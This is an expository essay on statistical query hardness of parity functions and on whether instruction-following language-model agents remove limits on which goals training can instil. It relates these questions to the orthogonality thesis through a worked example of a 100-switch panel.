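# Does Learning to Follow Instructions Remove the Limits on Which Goals an AI Can Be Trained to Pursue?

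## Background: hard-to-learn functions, gradient descent and arbitrary goals

Statistical query lower bounds are theorems in computational learning theory, the branch of computer science that studies how many examples and how much computation it takes to learn a rule from data. They show that a large family of learning methods cannot find certain simple rules with any feasible amount of data and computation. On the usual reading, that family includes gradient descent, the procedure used to train nearly all modern AI. Gradient descent repeatedly makes small changes to a neural network's numerical weights in the direction that reduces its average error on training examples. If developers use gradient descent to give AI systems goals, and some goals take the form of these hard rules, then it seems that nobody can train a system to pursue them. A common reply is that a system can learn to follow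 instructions in general and then be told the goal. The dispute is over how far this would remove the limit.

### A panel of 100 switches

Suppose a panel has 100 on/off switches. The panel is in a good state when an odd number of ten particular switches are on, and the other ninety have no effect. A learner is given random settings of the whole panel, each labeled good or bad, with every switch equally likely to be on or off. The learner isn't told which ten switches matter.

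The rule here is a parity function, which indicates whether an odd number of the bits in a fixed subset are 1. Each subset gives a different function. The panel uses $n = 100$ bits and subsets of size $k = 10$, so there are $\binom{100}{10}$, or about $1.7 \times 10^{13}$, possible rules. Specifying one takes about 44 bits, roughly the information in six typed characters.

In principle, few examples are needed to identify the rule. A wrong subset predicts the label of a random setting correctly half the time, so each new example eliminates about half of the wrong subsets that remain. After 54 examples, the chance that any wrong subset remains is below one in a thousand. More generally, Singhal, Mishra and colleagues (2025) state in *LLM Priors for ERM over Programs* that a rule with a short description needs a number of examples roughly proportional to the length of that description, provided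 that the learner can try all the descriptions of that length. For the panel, that means trying 17 trillion subsets.

For many rules, a learner can avoid the exhaustive search by improving a guess bit by bit. Suppose the panel were in a good state when at least six of the ten switches that matter were on. The state would then be good 50% of the time when any one of those switches was on and about 25% of the time when it was off, so a learner could find the ten one after another by comparing averages.

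With parity, a nearly correct guess matches the truth no more often than a completely wrong one. If each switch is written as $+1$ or $-1$, the parity of a subset is (up to a sign) the product of its switches. Suppose a guess has nine of the ten switches right and one wrong. When the guess is multiplied by the truth, the nine shared switches cancel because each appears twice, leaving the product of the missing switch and the wrong one. That product is $+1$ for half of all settings and $-1$ for the other half, so the guess agrees with the truth exactly half the time, as it would with all ten switches wrong. *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022) concludes that a wrong guess's correlation with the truth can't show which of its switches are right, or how many.

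### Learning from averages

Kearns (1998), in *Efficient Noise-Tolerant Learning from Statistical Queries*, turned this observation into a theorem. He was looking for algorithms that could survive mislabelled examples, and to get them he defined a learner that never receives a single example. It submits a query, which is a function $q$ of a setting $x$ and its label $f(x)$, along with a tolerance $\tau$. In reply it gets some number $v$ that lies within $\tau$ of the true average:

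$$|v - \mathbb{E}[q(x, f(x))]| \le \tau$$

For the panel, a query might be how often switch 17 is on and the state is good at the same time. The true answer is 0.25 whether or not switch 17 matters, and at a tolerance of 0.01 the reply may be anything from 0.24 to 0.26. An algorithm that uses only such replies is a statistical query learner, or SQ learner. It is efficient if the number of queries and the precision $1/\tau$ both grow no faster than a polynomial in $n$.

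Kearns proved that no efficient SQ learner for parities exists. For any fixed query, the true answer varies little across the $2^n$ possible hidden subsets, with variance at most $1/2^{n+2}$. A reply equal to the average answer is therefore within tolerance for nearly every subset, so nearly all the subsets are still candidates after any feasible number of such replies. Unlike most results on computational hardness, this proof doesn't depend on an unproven assumption.

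Kearns had presented the result at a conference some years before the journal version, and in the meantime Blum, Furst and colleagues (1994), in *Weakly Learning DNF and Characterizing Statistical Query Learning Using Fourier Analysis*, generalised it. What sets the number of queries, they showed, is how many nearly uncorrelated functions the class contains. The survey by Reyzin (2020), *Statistical Queries and Statistical Algorithms*, gives the bound in a form that one can put numbers into. If a class contains $d$ functions whose correlations with one another are all at most $1/d$, then a learner with tolerance no finer than $\tau$ needs at least

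$$\frac{d\tau^2 - 1}{2}$$

queries, even to do slightly better than chance. Any two different ten-switch parities have a correlation of exactly zero, so $d$ is the full $1.7 \times 10^{13}$. At a tolerance of 0.01 the learner needs about 865 million queries. At 0.001 it needs only about 8.7 million, but estimating each answer that precisely takes about a hundred times as many examples, so nothing is gained.

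The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains the factor $\tau^2$ through Fourier analysis. The squares of a query's correlations with all the parities add up to at most 1, so at most $1/\tau^2$ parities can have a correlation of $\tau$ or more with it. For all the others, a reply of zero is within tolerance. When $\tau$ is 0.01, one query tests at most 10,000 of the 17 trillion subsets. For general $n$ and $k$, Barak and colleagues write that the number of queries divided by $\tau^2$ must be at least on the order of $n^k$, which is little better than going through the subsets one by one.

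A class is SQ-hard when every SQ learner needs either a very large number of queries or very precise answers to them. Parities are the standard and cleanest example. Reyzin also lists decision trees, finite automata and formulas in disjunctive normal form (an "or" of several "and" conditions), which are SQ-hard because each class can encode many parities.

### Why a gradient step counts as a set of queries

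Let $h_w(x)$ be the output of a network with weights $w$, let $y$ be the label, and let the loss be half the squared error. The derivative of the average loss with respect to one weight $w_j$ is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[h_w(x)\,\frac{\partial h_w(x)}{\partial w_j}\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[y\,\frac{\partial h_w(x)}{\partial w_j}\right]$$

The part without $y$ is the same whichever ten switches matter, so the step can reveal information about the hidden subset only through the other part, the correlation between the label and $\partial h_w/\partial w_j$. This correlation is an average over the data of a function of the setting and the label. It is therefore a statistical query, with rounding error and sampling noise acting as the tolerance. A step of gradient descent amounts to one such query per weight.

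The answers give gradient descent almost no signal. For a derivative that stays between $-1$ and $1$, the typical correlation with a ten-switch parity (the root mean square over all the subsets) is at most $2.4 \times 10^{-7}$. The noise in an average over $m$ examples is about $1/\sqrt{m}$, so a batch would need about $10^{13}$ examples for the signal to stand out.

Abbe and Sandon (2020), in *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning*, worked out what this does to a whole training run. They define the cross-predictability of a class as the average squared correlation between two functions drawn from it at random. For the panel it is $1/\binom{100}{10}$, about $6 \times 10^{-14}$, since two draws correlate only if they happen to be the same function. For gradient descent with batches of $m$ examples and random noise of size $\sigma$ on the gradients, they prove that

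$$\text{error} \ge \frac{1}{2} - \frac{J}{\sigma}\left(\frac{1}{m} + \text{cross-predictability}\right)^{1/4}$$

where $J$, the "junk flow", adds up the gradient steps that the same run would take if the labels were random. An error of one half is coin-flipping. With huge batches and a tiny cross-predictability the bracket nearly vanishes, and the network stays close to coin-flipping whatever its architecture and starting weights. With $m = 1$ the inequality rules out very little.

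These results describe how the difficulty grows with the number of switches, and at 100 switches they don't rule out learning by a large network. A network with a billion weights makes a billion queries in a single step, more than the 865 million above. But the bound allows for queries designed to test 10,000 subsets each, and the derivatives in a randomly initialised network are very different from such queries. Enlarging the panel also quickly restores the margin, since with 20 relevant switches out of 200 there are about $1.6 \times 10^{27}$ subsets.

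Small experiments agree with the theory. *Provable limitations of deep learning* (Abbe and Sandon, 2018) describes one that used random images of a 13-by-13 grid. Each square was black with probability one half, and each image was labelled by whether its number of black squares was odd or even. An ordinary network with three hidden layers, trained on 1,000 of these images, fitted them but did no better than guessing on new ones.

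### Where the theorem stops

The theorem limits the search for an unknown member of a class, not what a network can represent. A two-layer network with ten hidden units can compute the panel's rule, and anyone who knew the ten switches could set its weights by hand. Malach, Yehudai and colleagues (2021) stress this gap between representing and learning a function in *The Connection Between Approximation, Depth Separation and Learnability in Neural Networks*, noting that efficient SQ learning of parities fails even when the learner's hypotheses include every parity exactly.

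The examples also have to arrive at random. A learner that could operate the panel itself would need only 101 trials. It would note the state, flip each switch alone, and list the switches that changed the result.

The difficulty also depends on the learner working from averages, since an algorithm with access to individual examples can solve for the subset quickly by Gaussian elimination. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) is the version of gradient descent that uses a small random batch at each step. *On the Power of Differentiable Learning versus PAC and SQ Learning* (Abbe, Kamath and colleagues, 2021) shows that whether SGD is limited to averages depends on the batch size $b$ and the rounding error $\rho$ of the gradients. When $b$ is much larger than $\log(n)/\rho^2$, SGD can learn only what a statistical query (SQ) learner, which works from averages, can learn. When $b$ is below $1/(8\rho)$,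 SGD on a suitable network can imitate any algorithm that learns from examples, including Gaussian elimination. With a rounding error of 0.001, batches of fewer than 125 examples are small enough for this.

So exact or small-batch SGD can escape the theorem, but the networks that do so are unusual. Their designers build another learning algorithm into the starting weights and use the gradient updates to run it. Barzilai and Shamir (2026), in *Limitations of SGD for Multi-Index Models Beyond Statistical Queries*, call this construction highly synthetic. They also call the formal link between SQ bounds and real SGD "tenuous", because the SQ model lets an adversary choose the errors, whereas the noise in real SGD comes from the random choice of examples. They close part of this gap, where the SQ argument was weakest, by proving without the SQ model that plain SGD, using one example at a time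 on two-layer networks, cannot learn certain periodic functions (a continuous relative of parities) from any polynomial number of examples.

Gradient descent can still learn small parities. Barak and colleagues trained 15 kinds of network on parities of two to four bits out of at most 30. With suitable settings, all of them learned the rule within 100,000 steps, typically after a long stretch with no visible progress. Training time grew roughly as $n^k$ predicts, and somewhat faster on the larger instances. *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (2025) reports that an ordinary fully connected network needs at least about $n^{k-1}$ gradient steps to learn a $k$-bit parity. Researchers have proved this bound under particular assumptions and conjecture that it holds otherwise. For a panel of 100 switches, the bound is about 10,000 steps if three switches are relevant and $10^{18}$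 if ten are.

### The orthogonality thesis

SQ hardness appears to threaten the orthogonality thesis. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the thesis its standard form in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), which says that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky gave a strong form in *Orthogonality Thesis*, an entry in Arbital, which was an online reference work with many entries on AI alignment. The strong form adds that an agent with a given goal need be no more complicated or inefficient than the goal itself requires.

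Suppose an agent's final goal is to keep the panel in a good state. This is very easy for anyone who knows the ten switches: count how many are on and, if the number is even, flip one. The strong form therefore implies that an agent with this goal should need nothing special, and a programmer could write a simple one in a few lines. But developers train a neural network by rewarding some behaviour and penalising other behaviour, rather than writing its goals in code. If they can only mark random settings as good or bad, gradient descent gets almost no signal about which of 17 trillion goals they have in mind. The difficulty lies in getting the goal into the system, not in carrying it out.

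SQ hardness casts doubt on the practical claim that training can give a capable system more or less any goal its developers choose. It does not refute either version of the thesis. Bostrom says in a footnote that he is claiming logical possibility, and that giving a superintelligent agent some chosen goal might still be hard in practice. Arbital likewise restricts the claim to the space of possible designs and does not extend it to "every way of constructing agents".

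### Instruction-following agents

The systems that people now use as agents are built on a language model, a neural network that takes in text and predicts what comes next, one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Developers first pretrain the model by gradient descent on an enormous body of text. They then train it further on many kinds of instructions, partly by showing it good responses to imitate and partly by reinforcing those of its own responses that people or automatic checks rate highly. The resulting model takes a description (a text or program that states a goal) and produces behaviour to match, so it does not learn each task from labelled examples of that task.

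Many of these models write intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Each token the model writes becomes part of its input, so the chain works as scratch paper. For example, the model can count something, write down the count, and use it a few lines later. Developers also connect the model to tools. To call a tool, the model writes a request in a fixed format, such as a short program. Other software carries out the request and adds the result to the model's input, and the model continues from there. An agent is a model running in such a loop, reading results and choosing its next action until it judges the task complete.

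Suppose someone gives such an agent control of the panel and an instruction that lists the ten switches and asks it to keep an odd number of them on. The agent reads the positions, writes out which of the ten are on, counts them, and calls a tool to flip one if the count is even. No gradient descent takes place, so the weights don't change. The instruction contains the 44 bits needed to identify the ten switches, which no feasible number of averaged examples would have supplied.

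## The argument: one general skill in place of a separate lesson for each goal

The agent with the written instruction kept the panel in a good state without learning the rule from examples. The relocation argument extends this to goals in general. It accepts the SQ theorems and disputes what they limit:

1. SQ hardness is the cost of identifying an unknown function from averaged examples.
2. A description identifies the function directly, so an agent that has the description avoids this cost.
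3. One learned map from descriptions and situations to behaviour then serves every goal that someone can describe.
4. When a goal calls for a hard computation, the agent can write a program and have an ordinary computer run it.
5. So SQ hardness limits only which descriptions the agent can parse and act on.

The map in premise 3 is the instruction interpreter, written $U(\text{description}, \text{situation})$. Without it, each goal $g$ needs its own lesson, in which a network learns from examples the function $f_g$ that gives the right behaviour in each situation $x$. With it, training happens once, and for any goal $g$ with a description $d_g$,

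$$U(d_g, x) = f_g(x)$$

On the panel, let the description be a string $s$ of 100 bits, with a 1 for each of the ten switches that matter, and let $x$ be the current setting. The state is good when $s_1x_1 + s_2x_2 + \dots + s_{100}x_{100}$ is odd. For a fixed $s$, this is one of the 17 trillion parity functions. If $s$ is an input as well, it is a single function of 200 bits, and the 17 trillion rules are just different values of its first argument. The SQ bound for the panel counts the rules that a learner has to tell apart, and a learner that already has this function and reads $s$ has none to tell apart. (Whether gradient descent can find the function is a separate matter.)

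### What a description supplies

The instruction "keep an odd number of these switches on," followed by the numbers of ten switches on the panel, fits on one line. If the switches are numbered from 00 to 99, the list has 20 digits, which can carry about 66 bits. Identifying the subset takes 44 of those bits, and nearly all the rest encode the order of the numbers, which doesn't affect the rule. An agent that reads the list narrows 17 trillion candidate subsets to one.

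The 44 bits have to come from somebody who already knows the ten switches. Developers who want to give a system a particular goal often know the rule, and they can convey it by labelling examples or by describing it.

*On the Power of Context-Enhanced Learning in LLMs* (Zhu, Panigrahi and Arora, 2025) compared the two channels on a made-up translation task. Each of $d$ steps shifts a string of letters by one place, then replaces every pair of letters using a phrasebook that lists a replacement for each possible pair. With five steps and alphabets of eight letters, the phrasebooks hold about 1,480 bits, and each letter of the output depends on ten letters of the input. The length of the description grows in proportion to $d$, while the number of nearly uncorrelated translations, which determines how hard the task is for an SQ learner, grows exponentially.

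Zhu and colleagues trained a small language model, Llama 3.2 3B, on many such tasks. Each task had its own random phrasebooks and only one example, so memorising phrasebooks did not help. After training, the model could translate correctly using new phrasebooks in its prompt (the text that a model receives as input). Llama 3.2 3B could not learn the task from input-output pairs alone. The trained model is a small instruction interpreter that takes phrasebooks as its descriptions.

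A description can also help when it is part of the training data. Cook, Sapora and colleagues (2025) found in *Programming by Backprop* that a single instruction in the data could replace up to 100 examples of carrying it out. Models still followed instructions more reliably when the instructions were in the prompt.

### Identifying, evaluating and achieving a goal

An agent that pursues a goal has to do three things: identify the goal, evaluate whether a given state meets it, and find actions that bring such a state about. On the panel, this means knowing which ten switches matter, counting how many are on, and flipping one if the count is even. These are different tasks, though all three are easy here once the agent has the instruction. In chess, a sentence identifies the goal and any player can recognise checkmate, but finding moves that force it may be very hard. In other cases, the hard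 part is identifying the goal. Most people recognise a friend's face at a glance but could not describe it well enough for a stranger to pick it out of a crowd. SQ hardness is also a difficulty of identification.

The relocation argument has an ancestor in Yudkowsky's case for the orthogonality thesis. Arbital describes aliens who credibly offer people a million dollars' worth of new wealth for every paperclip they make. People would have no special intellectual difficulty in earning the money. They would ask how many paperclips a given plan would produce, and how to search for a plan that produces many. Neither answer depends on why anyone wants paperclips. An agent that wanted them for their own sake could ask the same questions and answer them equally well. So if an agent could work out how to make paperclips for pay, no further cognitive difficulty stands between it and wanting them.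 (Yudkowsky's proviso is that the goal must be computationally tractable.)

Yudkowsky's questions cover evaluation and the search for actions. They don't cover identification, because the aliens state what they are paying for. Suppose the aliens instead paid for good states of the panel, kept the ten switches secret, and published only rough averages over random settings. Even very clever people could not set out to earn the money, because they would not know what the job was. The comparison with a paid worker thus takes premise 2 for granted by assuming that somebody has told the worker what to do.

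Armstrong (2012), in *General purpose intelligence*, made a similar argument from human motives. Many people would work hard at almost any task with a gun to their head, and the gun would not change their intelligence. Armstrong suggested building the gunman and the victim into one AI. The gunman would hold the goal and punish failure, and the victim, a capable component that cared above all about its own survival, would do the work. The gunman could be quite simple, because it would only have to check progress towards its goal. Armstrong excluded goals that were too complex to be workable, such as one that takes five planets' worth of material to describe, which fails at identification, or one that takes five years to check each time, which fails at evaluation.

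He also argued that planning is a general skill. If someone could build an oracle, a superintelligent system that accurately answers questions about the world, then a less capable AI with any goal could ask it what each action would lead to and choose the one that best serves that goal. In this design, as in premise 3, the ability that is hard to build is the same for every goal.

### One network that can run any program

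Premise 3 requires $U$, a network of fixed size, to handle the unlimited number of goals that people can describe. *Ask, and It Shall Be Given* (Qiu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) proves that this is possible for transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models, when the descriptions are programs. There is one finite transformer $\Gamma$ such that, for every computable function $\varphi$ (any function that some program can compute), there is a finite prompt $\pi_\varphi$ with which $\Gamma$ computes $\varphi(x)$ for every input $x$. In the notation above, $U(\pi_\varphi, x) = \varphi(x)$. This property is called Turing completeness, after the Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer.

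The theorem can't be satisfied by memorising every function or by listing all the answers in the prompt. The same network has to work for every function, and a finite network can't have memorised infinitely many functions. The prompt for a given function has to work for every input, and a finite prompt can't list the answers for infinitely many inputs.

Qiu and colleagues designed the network around a very simple computer, a two-tape Post–Turing machine. It has two endless tapes, A and B, whose cells each hold a 0 or a 1, and a head that points to one cell on each tape. A program for the machine is a numbered list of instructions of only a few kinds:

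- move one of the heads one cell left or right;
- write 0 or 1 in the cell under a head;
- jump to another instruction if that cell holds a 0, or if it holds a 1;
- halt.

The input starts on tape A, and the output ends up there. A program that checks the panel could keep a running answer in one cell of tape B. It would move along tape A to each of the ten switches and flip that cell between 0 and 1 whenever a switch was on. At the end the cell would hold a 1 if the state was good, and the program would copy it to tape A. A few hundred instructions would be enough, most of them moves.

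The prompt $\pi_\varphi$ encodes the program using an alphabet of 23 tokens. Jumps can be of any length, so a fixed alphabet can't have a token for each destination, and a row of plus or minus tokens instead shows how many instructions to jump forward or back.

The network runs the program by writing a chain of thought that records each instruction it executes and, for each jump, whether the condition held. It doesn't write out the contents of the tapes because it can recover them from this record. Adding up a head's left and right moves gives its position, and the head reads the last symbol written there. The network does this lookup with attention, the mechanism a transformer uses to draw on earlier tokens. The input is also written as a record of imaginary steps that put it on tape A.

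The chain of thought is essential. Qiu and colleagues cite an earlier proof that transformers without one cannot compute even a function as simple as parity on inputs of arbitrary length. The chain can also be long, since simulating $t$ steps of a two-tape Turing machine takes $O(t)$ tokens, meaning at most some constant times $t$. Turing machines with more tapes can be faster, but simulating them on two tapes adds a logarithmic factor, so the chain needs $O(t \log t)$ tokens in general. For a computation of a million steps, the extra factor is about 20.

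The proof assumes that arithmetic inside the network is exact and that attention selects only the highest-scoring tokens, whereas real models spread attention over many. Exactness matters because the lookup must distinguish scores that are very close together. For a record of $I$ tokens, the gaps can shrink in proportion to $1/I^5$, which for 1,000 tokens is on the order of $10^{-15}$. Qiu and colleagues calculate that $O(\log(n+t))$ bits of precision are enough for an input of length $n$. This requirement grows slowly, but no fixed precision is enough for all inputs.

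Other constructions need less precision. *Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete* (2025) proves that a transformer with a fixed number of bits is enough if its context window, the stretch of text it can take in at once, grows with the memory the computation needs. However, *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents* (Qiao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) proves that, for a common transformer design, no single network of fixed precision can do even ordinary arithmetic on inputs of unlimited length. One problem is that rounding eventually gives different positions the same code. None of this affects the panel, which has only 100 switches.

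### From existence to training

The theorem proves that such a network exists, but not that training would find one, because Qiu and colleagues constructed the network themselves and did not train any networks.

Trained models can also run arbitrary programs, in a limited sense. In *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini (2024) took a universal machine, which can run any program it receives as data, and expressed it as 2,027 simple rules for extending a string of symbols. They then found a single prompt that made Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro apply every rule correctly. The model could therefore, in principle, carry out any computation, as long as outside software kept feeding it the next part of an ever-growing string. *Position* (2026) argues that such results depend heavily on how the surrounding system manages the model's context.

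A network doesn't need training for this. Lewandowski, Machado and Schuurmans (2026), in *Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding*, repeated the test with a machine of 1,857 rules and networks whose weights were still random. They trained a separate codebook to translate between the machine's symbols and the network's inputs and outputs, and with it the networks above a certain size passed. The researchers conclude that training improves a model's "programmability", or how easy it is to find a prompt that produces the desired behaviour.

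Universality is therefore too weak to establish premise 3. A random network could in principle run a program that looks after the panel, but only someone with a codebook fitted to its random weights could get it to do so. The relocation argument needs a $U$ that works with descriptions people can actually write.

Training has produced such a map for one small programming language. Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Training Transformers as a Universal Computer*, trained a transformer with 59.5 million weights on randomly generated programs. The transformer then ran programs written by people, including binary multiplication, with every token correct, even when the run was about 60 times longer than any in training. But the training data included the correct result of each small step, and a program leaves much less room for interpretation than a goal stated in English.

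Even a perfect network of this kind would be a slow computer, which is why the argument needs premise 4. An ordinary processor performs a billion simple steps in about a second. At $t \log t$ tokens, ignoring the constant factor, a chain of thought for a billion steps would be about 30 billion tokens long and take more than nine years to write at 100 tokens a second. With code execution, the model only has to write the program and read the result. External memory and tools also remove the limit on handling inputs of unlimited length, since Qiao and colleagues prove that agents made of fixed-precision transformers, a memory and simple tools can carry out any computation.

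### Where each premise could fail

Premise 1 is safest for formal SQ learners. Abbe and Sandon note that exact SGD with carefully chosen starting weights can escape the bound, but this doesn't harm the argument, because it only means there is less of a limit to relocate. A more serious problem would be gradient descent also failing on a single fixed function that anyone can state. This happened in Abbe and Sandon's grid experiment, where there was only one rule to learn. $U$ is also a single fixed function, so it might be hard to learn for the same reason.

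Premise 2 fails when nobody has a description of the desired behaviour. Someone who has only examples must first find words that produce it, which can be hard. *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proves that deciding whether any prompt of moderate length makes a given transformer produce the desired answers to a set of questions is NP-complete, even for a single question. This means the problem is as hard as any problem whose solutions are quick to check.

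Premise 3 could fail if training produces a good map for many descriptions but not for all of them. Zhu and colleagues taught their model to use phrasebooks, which gives no reason to expect it to follow a program for a two-tape machine. Yu and colleagues also proved that, for some sets of questions, no single transformer can give every possible set of answers in response to prompts of moderate length. This is consistent with Qiu and colleagues' theorem, which doesn't limit prompt length, but it means that "every goal that someone can describe" may leave out many goals.

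Premise 4 holds only if the agent writes a correct program and the program finishes in a reasonable time. Running code makes a feasible computation much faster, but it does not help with a goal that no feasible computation can achieve.

The conclusion could also be true without establishing the orthogonality thesis, which is about an agent's final goals rather than what it can do when given a description. An agent that keeps the panel in a good state because its instructions say so may be more like the people the aliens pay than like an agent that wants paperclips for their own sake.

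## Why the map from instructions to behaviour can itself be hard to learn

Premise 3 of the relocation argument requires that training find the instruction interpreter $U$. The SQ bounds concern classes of functions, and $U$ is a single function, so they do not at first seem to rule this out.

Shoshani and Shamir (2025) point out in *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks* that an algorithm can "learn" any fixed function by ignoring the data and returning that function. So a proof that $U$ is hard to learn has to be about particular networks and training methods that nobody designed with $U$ in mind.

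Standard networks do fail on single fixed functions, as one did in the grid experiment. Kearns's theorem doesn't explain this failure, because it proves only that every SQ algorithm fails on some parity, which may differ from one algorithm to the next.

### How one function becomes a class

In a fully connected network, every unit in the first layer receives all the inputs, each multiplied by its own weight. Developers usually draw the starting weights independently from one distribution, so before training nothing distinguishes switch 17 from switch 62. If someone swaps the cables of those two switches, every possible training run on the original panel has an equally likely counterpart on the rewired panel, with the two switches' weights exchanged throughout. The network therefore learns the rewired rule exactly as often as the original. The same holds for any rewiring, so a network that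 can learn one ten-switch parity from starting weights drawn this way can learn any of the 17 trillion.

A function's orbit is the set of functions you get by reordering its inputs. An orbit is a class of functions, so the bounds for classes apply to it. If the functions in an orbit are almost uncorrelated, the orbit's cross-predictability is tiny and gradient descent can't learn it, which means gradient descent can't learn the original function either.

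Abbe and Boix-Adserà (2022), in *On the non-universality of deep learning*, turned this argument into a general theorem. Let $G$ be a group of changes to the inputs, such as reorderings, that make no difference to how training goes. The alignment of a function $f$ is

$$C = \max_h \; \mathbb{E}_{g}\left[\big(\mathbb{E}_x[f(g(x))\,h(x)]\big)^2\right]$$

where $g$ is a random member of $G$ and $h$ can be any function whose average square is 1. If one function $h$ resembles most of the altered versions of $f$, then $C$ is large. If no function does, $C$ is tiny, and the network has nothing to move towards that would serve for all of them. Take noisy gradient descent with step size $\eta$, noise of size $\tau$ and gradients clipped to length $R$. The chance that $k$ steps bring the average squared error at least $\epsilon$ below that of always answering zero is at most

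$$\frac{\eta R\sqrt{kC}}{2\tau} + \frac{C}{\epsilon}$$

For a particular ten-switch parity, $C$ is $1/\binom{100}{10}$. If $\eta R$ equals $\tau$, the network needs about 17 trillion steps for a 50% chance of making any real progress.

When the starting weights are as likely to be negative as positive, swapping which position of a switch counts as "on" also makes no difference to training. Abbe and Boix-Adserà give an example in which this matters. Their function is 0 if the number of switches that are on is even, 1 if that number leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4, and −1 if it leaves a remainder of 3. Reordering the switches doesn't change this function, so its orbit under reordering has only one member. But reversing some of the switches produces different functions, and when the orbit includes these, the alignment is at most $2^{-d}$ for $d$ switches.

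They used both kinds of change to show that these networks can learn to predict a function of random bits noticeably better than chance exactly when the function has a noticeable correlation with some parity of very few, or nearly all, of the bits. Extra depth doesn't help, because a two-layer network can do this for any function that a deeper one can.

### Measuring the network before training

Calculating an orbit requires knowing the target function. Abbe, Cornacchia and colleagues (2022), in *An initial alignment between neural network and target is needed*, looked for a measure that requires only labelled examples. For each unit in the untrained network, they average the squared correlation between its output and the target over the random starting weights. They call the largest of these averages the initial alignment.

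They prove that if the initial alignment shrinks faster than any inverse polynomial in the number of inputs $n$, then noisy gradient descent can't learn a padded version of the target in polynomial time. The padded version is the same function with irrelevant inputs added to bring the total to $n^{1+\epsilon}$. The result holds for fully connected networks of any depth whose starting weights are drawn independently from one distribution. The proof uses the padded function's orbit, which is the set of functions produced by reordering its inputs. A low initial alignment means that the target has almost no correlation with parities of a few inputs. Reordering the padded function's inputs then moves most of its structure onto different inputs, so two reorderings hardly correlate.

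The padding is a real restriction, because gradient descent can learn some functions without padding but not with it. In a small experiment with 100 inputs, Abbe and colleagues compared a majority vote with a three-bit parity and a more complicated nine-bit function. The parity and the nine-bit function had initial alignments about a twentieth of the majority vote's, and the network did poorly on both after 100 passes of training.

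### A parity that has no orbit

This method does not cover the parity of all the inputs, which is the function the network failed to learn in the grid experiment. Reordering the inputs leaves this parity unchanged, so reordering does not produce a class of functions for the method to use.

Shoshani and Shamir closed part of the gap with a proof that uses no orbit. They studied networks with one hidden layer of ReLUs, which output their weighted sum when it is positive and zero otherwise. A network with $k+1$ ReLUs can compute a $k$-bit parity exactly. Training starts from Gaussian (bell-curve) random weights and adds Gaussian noise at every step. The loss is the negative of the average product of output and label. They show that the gradient depends on the correlation between the parity and a randomly weighted vote of the inputs. The average square of that correlation is below $6e^{-k/4}$,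 so for large $k$ the noise is much larger than the gradient and the weights move at random. After $T$ steps the average product of output and label is still below $e^{-k/18}$, except with a probability of roughly $T e^{-k/18}$.

This holds for each sufficiently large parity, not just the worst case. But the constants are weak. For 1,000 steps, the probability bound is uninformative unless at least 125 switches matter, which is more than the panel has. For squared error, which is more commonly used, Shoshani and Shamir proved a similar result only for a single unit, though they conjecture that parities are hard for an extremely broad class of networks.

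Whether training succeeds also depends on the starting weights. The clearest case is in *Learning High-Degree Parities* (2024), which studied parities of all but a few inputs. A two-layer network learns these parities perfectly if every first-layer weight starts at $+1$ or $-1$, but the same kind of network fails if it starts from Gaussian weights.

The difficulty doesn't have to come from traps in the error landscape either. *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (2026) considers the full parity in a network that combines its inputs in pairs, up a binary tree. The landscape has no bad local minima of minimum norm, but it does have a half-learned state from which every downhill path has order at least $n/2$, meaning that the path starts out almost perfectly flat.

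### The instruction interpreter for the panel

The same tools apply to $U$. The calculation below relies on these papers' theorems but is not taken from any of them. For a panel of $n$ switches, $U(s,x)$ is, as before, the sum of the products $s_ix_i$ modulo 2. Training is end-to-end, meaning the network is given only inputs and final answers. Each example has a random description, a random setting and the label "good" or "bad".

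A fully connected network with the usual random initialization has $2n$ inputs, and neither its architecture nor its initialization indicates which inputs are description bits or which description bit belongs to which switch. Reordering the inputs of $U$ gives a function that still splits them into $n$ pairs, multiplies within each pair and adds up the products, but may pair them differently. The orbit of $U$ under these reorderings therefore has one member for each way of pairing the $2n$ inputs.

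To compare two pairings, draw $2n$ points and join them with red lines for one pairing and blue lines for the other. Every point has one red and one blue line, so the lines form closed loops. (A pair that belongs to both pairings is a loop with just two points.) Write the outputs as $+1$ and $-1$. Different loops involve different inputs, so the correlation between the two functions is the product of one factor per loop, and averaging over the settings of a loop with $2m$ points gives a factor of $2^{-(m-1)}$. With $c$ loops in all, the correlation is

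$$2^{-(n-c)}$$

Identical pairings have $n$ loops and a correlation of 1. Most pairs of pairings have only a few loops.

The cross-predictability is the average of $4^{c-n}$ over all pairings. If one builds up the second pairing one pair at a time, the sum of $4^c$ comes to $4 \cdot 6 \cdot 8 \cdots (2n+2)$. The number of pairings is $1 \cdot 3 \cdot 5 \cdots (2n-1)$. Dividing the first by the second, and then by $4^n$, gives

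$$\text{cross-predictability} = \frac{n+1}{\binom{2n}{n}}$$

For $n = 2$, the four inputs have three pairings. Each pairing has a correlation of 1 with itself and $1/2$ with each of the other two, so the average squared correlation is $(1 + \tfrac14 + \tfrac14)/3 = \tfrac12$, which matches the formula. This average falls to about $1.5 \times 10^{-10}$ for 20 switches and about $1.1 \times 10^{-57}$ for all 100. With 100 switches and batches large enough for sampling noise not to matter, Abbe and Sandon's bound implies that the junk flow would have to be around $10^{14}$ times the gradient noise before the network could do much better than chance.

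Abbe and Boix-Adserà's criterion also rules out even weak learning of $U$, because $U$ has no noticeable correlation with small parities or with nearly full ones. Each product $s_ix_i$, written as $\pm1$, has a correlation of $+\tfrac12$ or $-\tfrac12$ with each of the four parities of its two inputs. Multiplying over the $n$ pairs gives $U$ a correlation of exactly $\pm 2^{-n}$ with each of the $4^n$ parities of its inputs. The criterion covers every symmetric distribution of starting weights, so the $\pm1$ start that makes nearly full parities learnable doesn't help here. The alignment is $4^{-n}$. With 100 switches, even if $\eta R$ is a million times $\tau$, a 50% chance of progress takes more than $10^{48}$ steps. The initial alignment of an ordinary ReLU in the first layer is about $3 \times 10^{-61}$.

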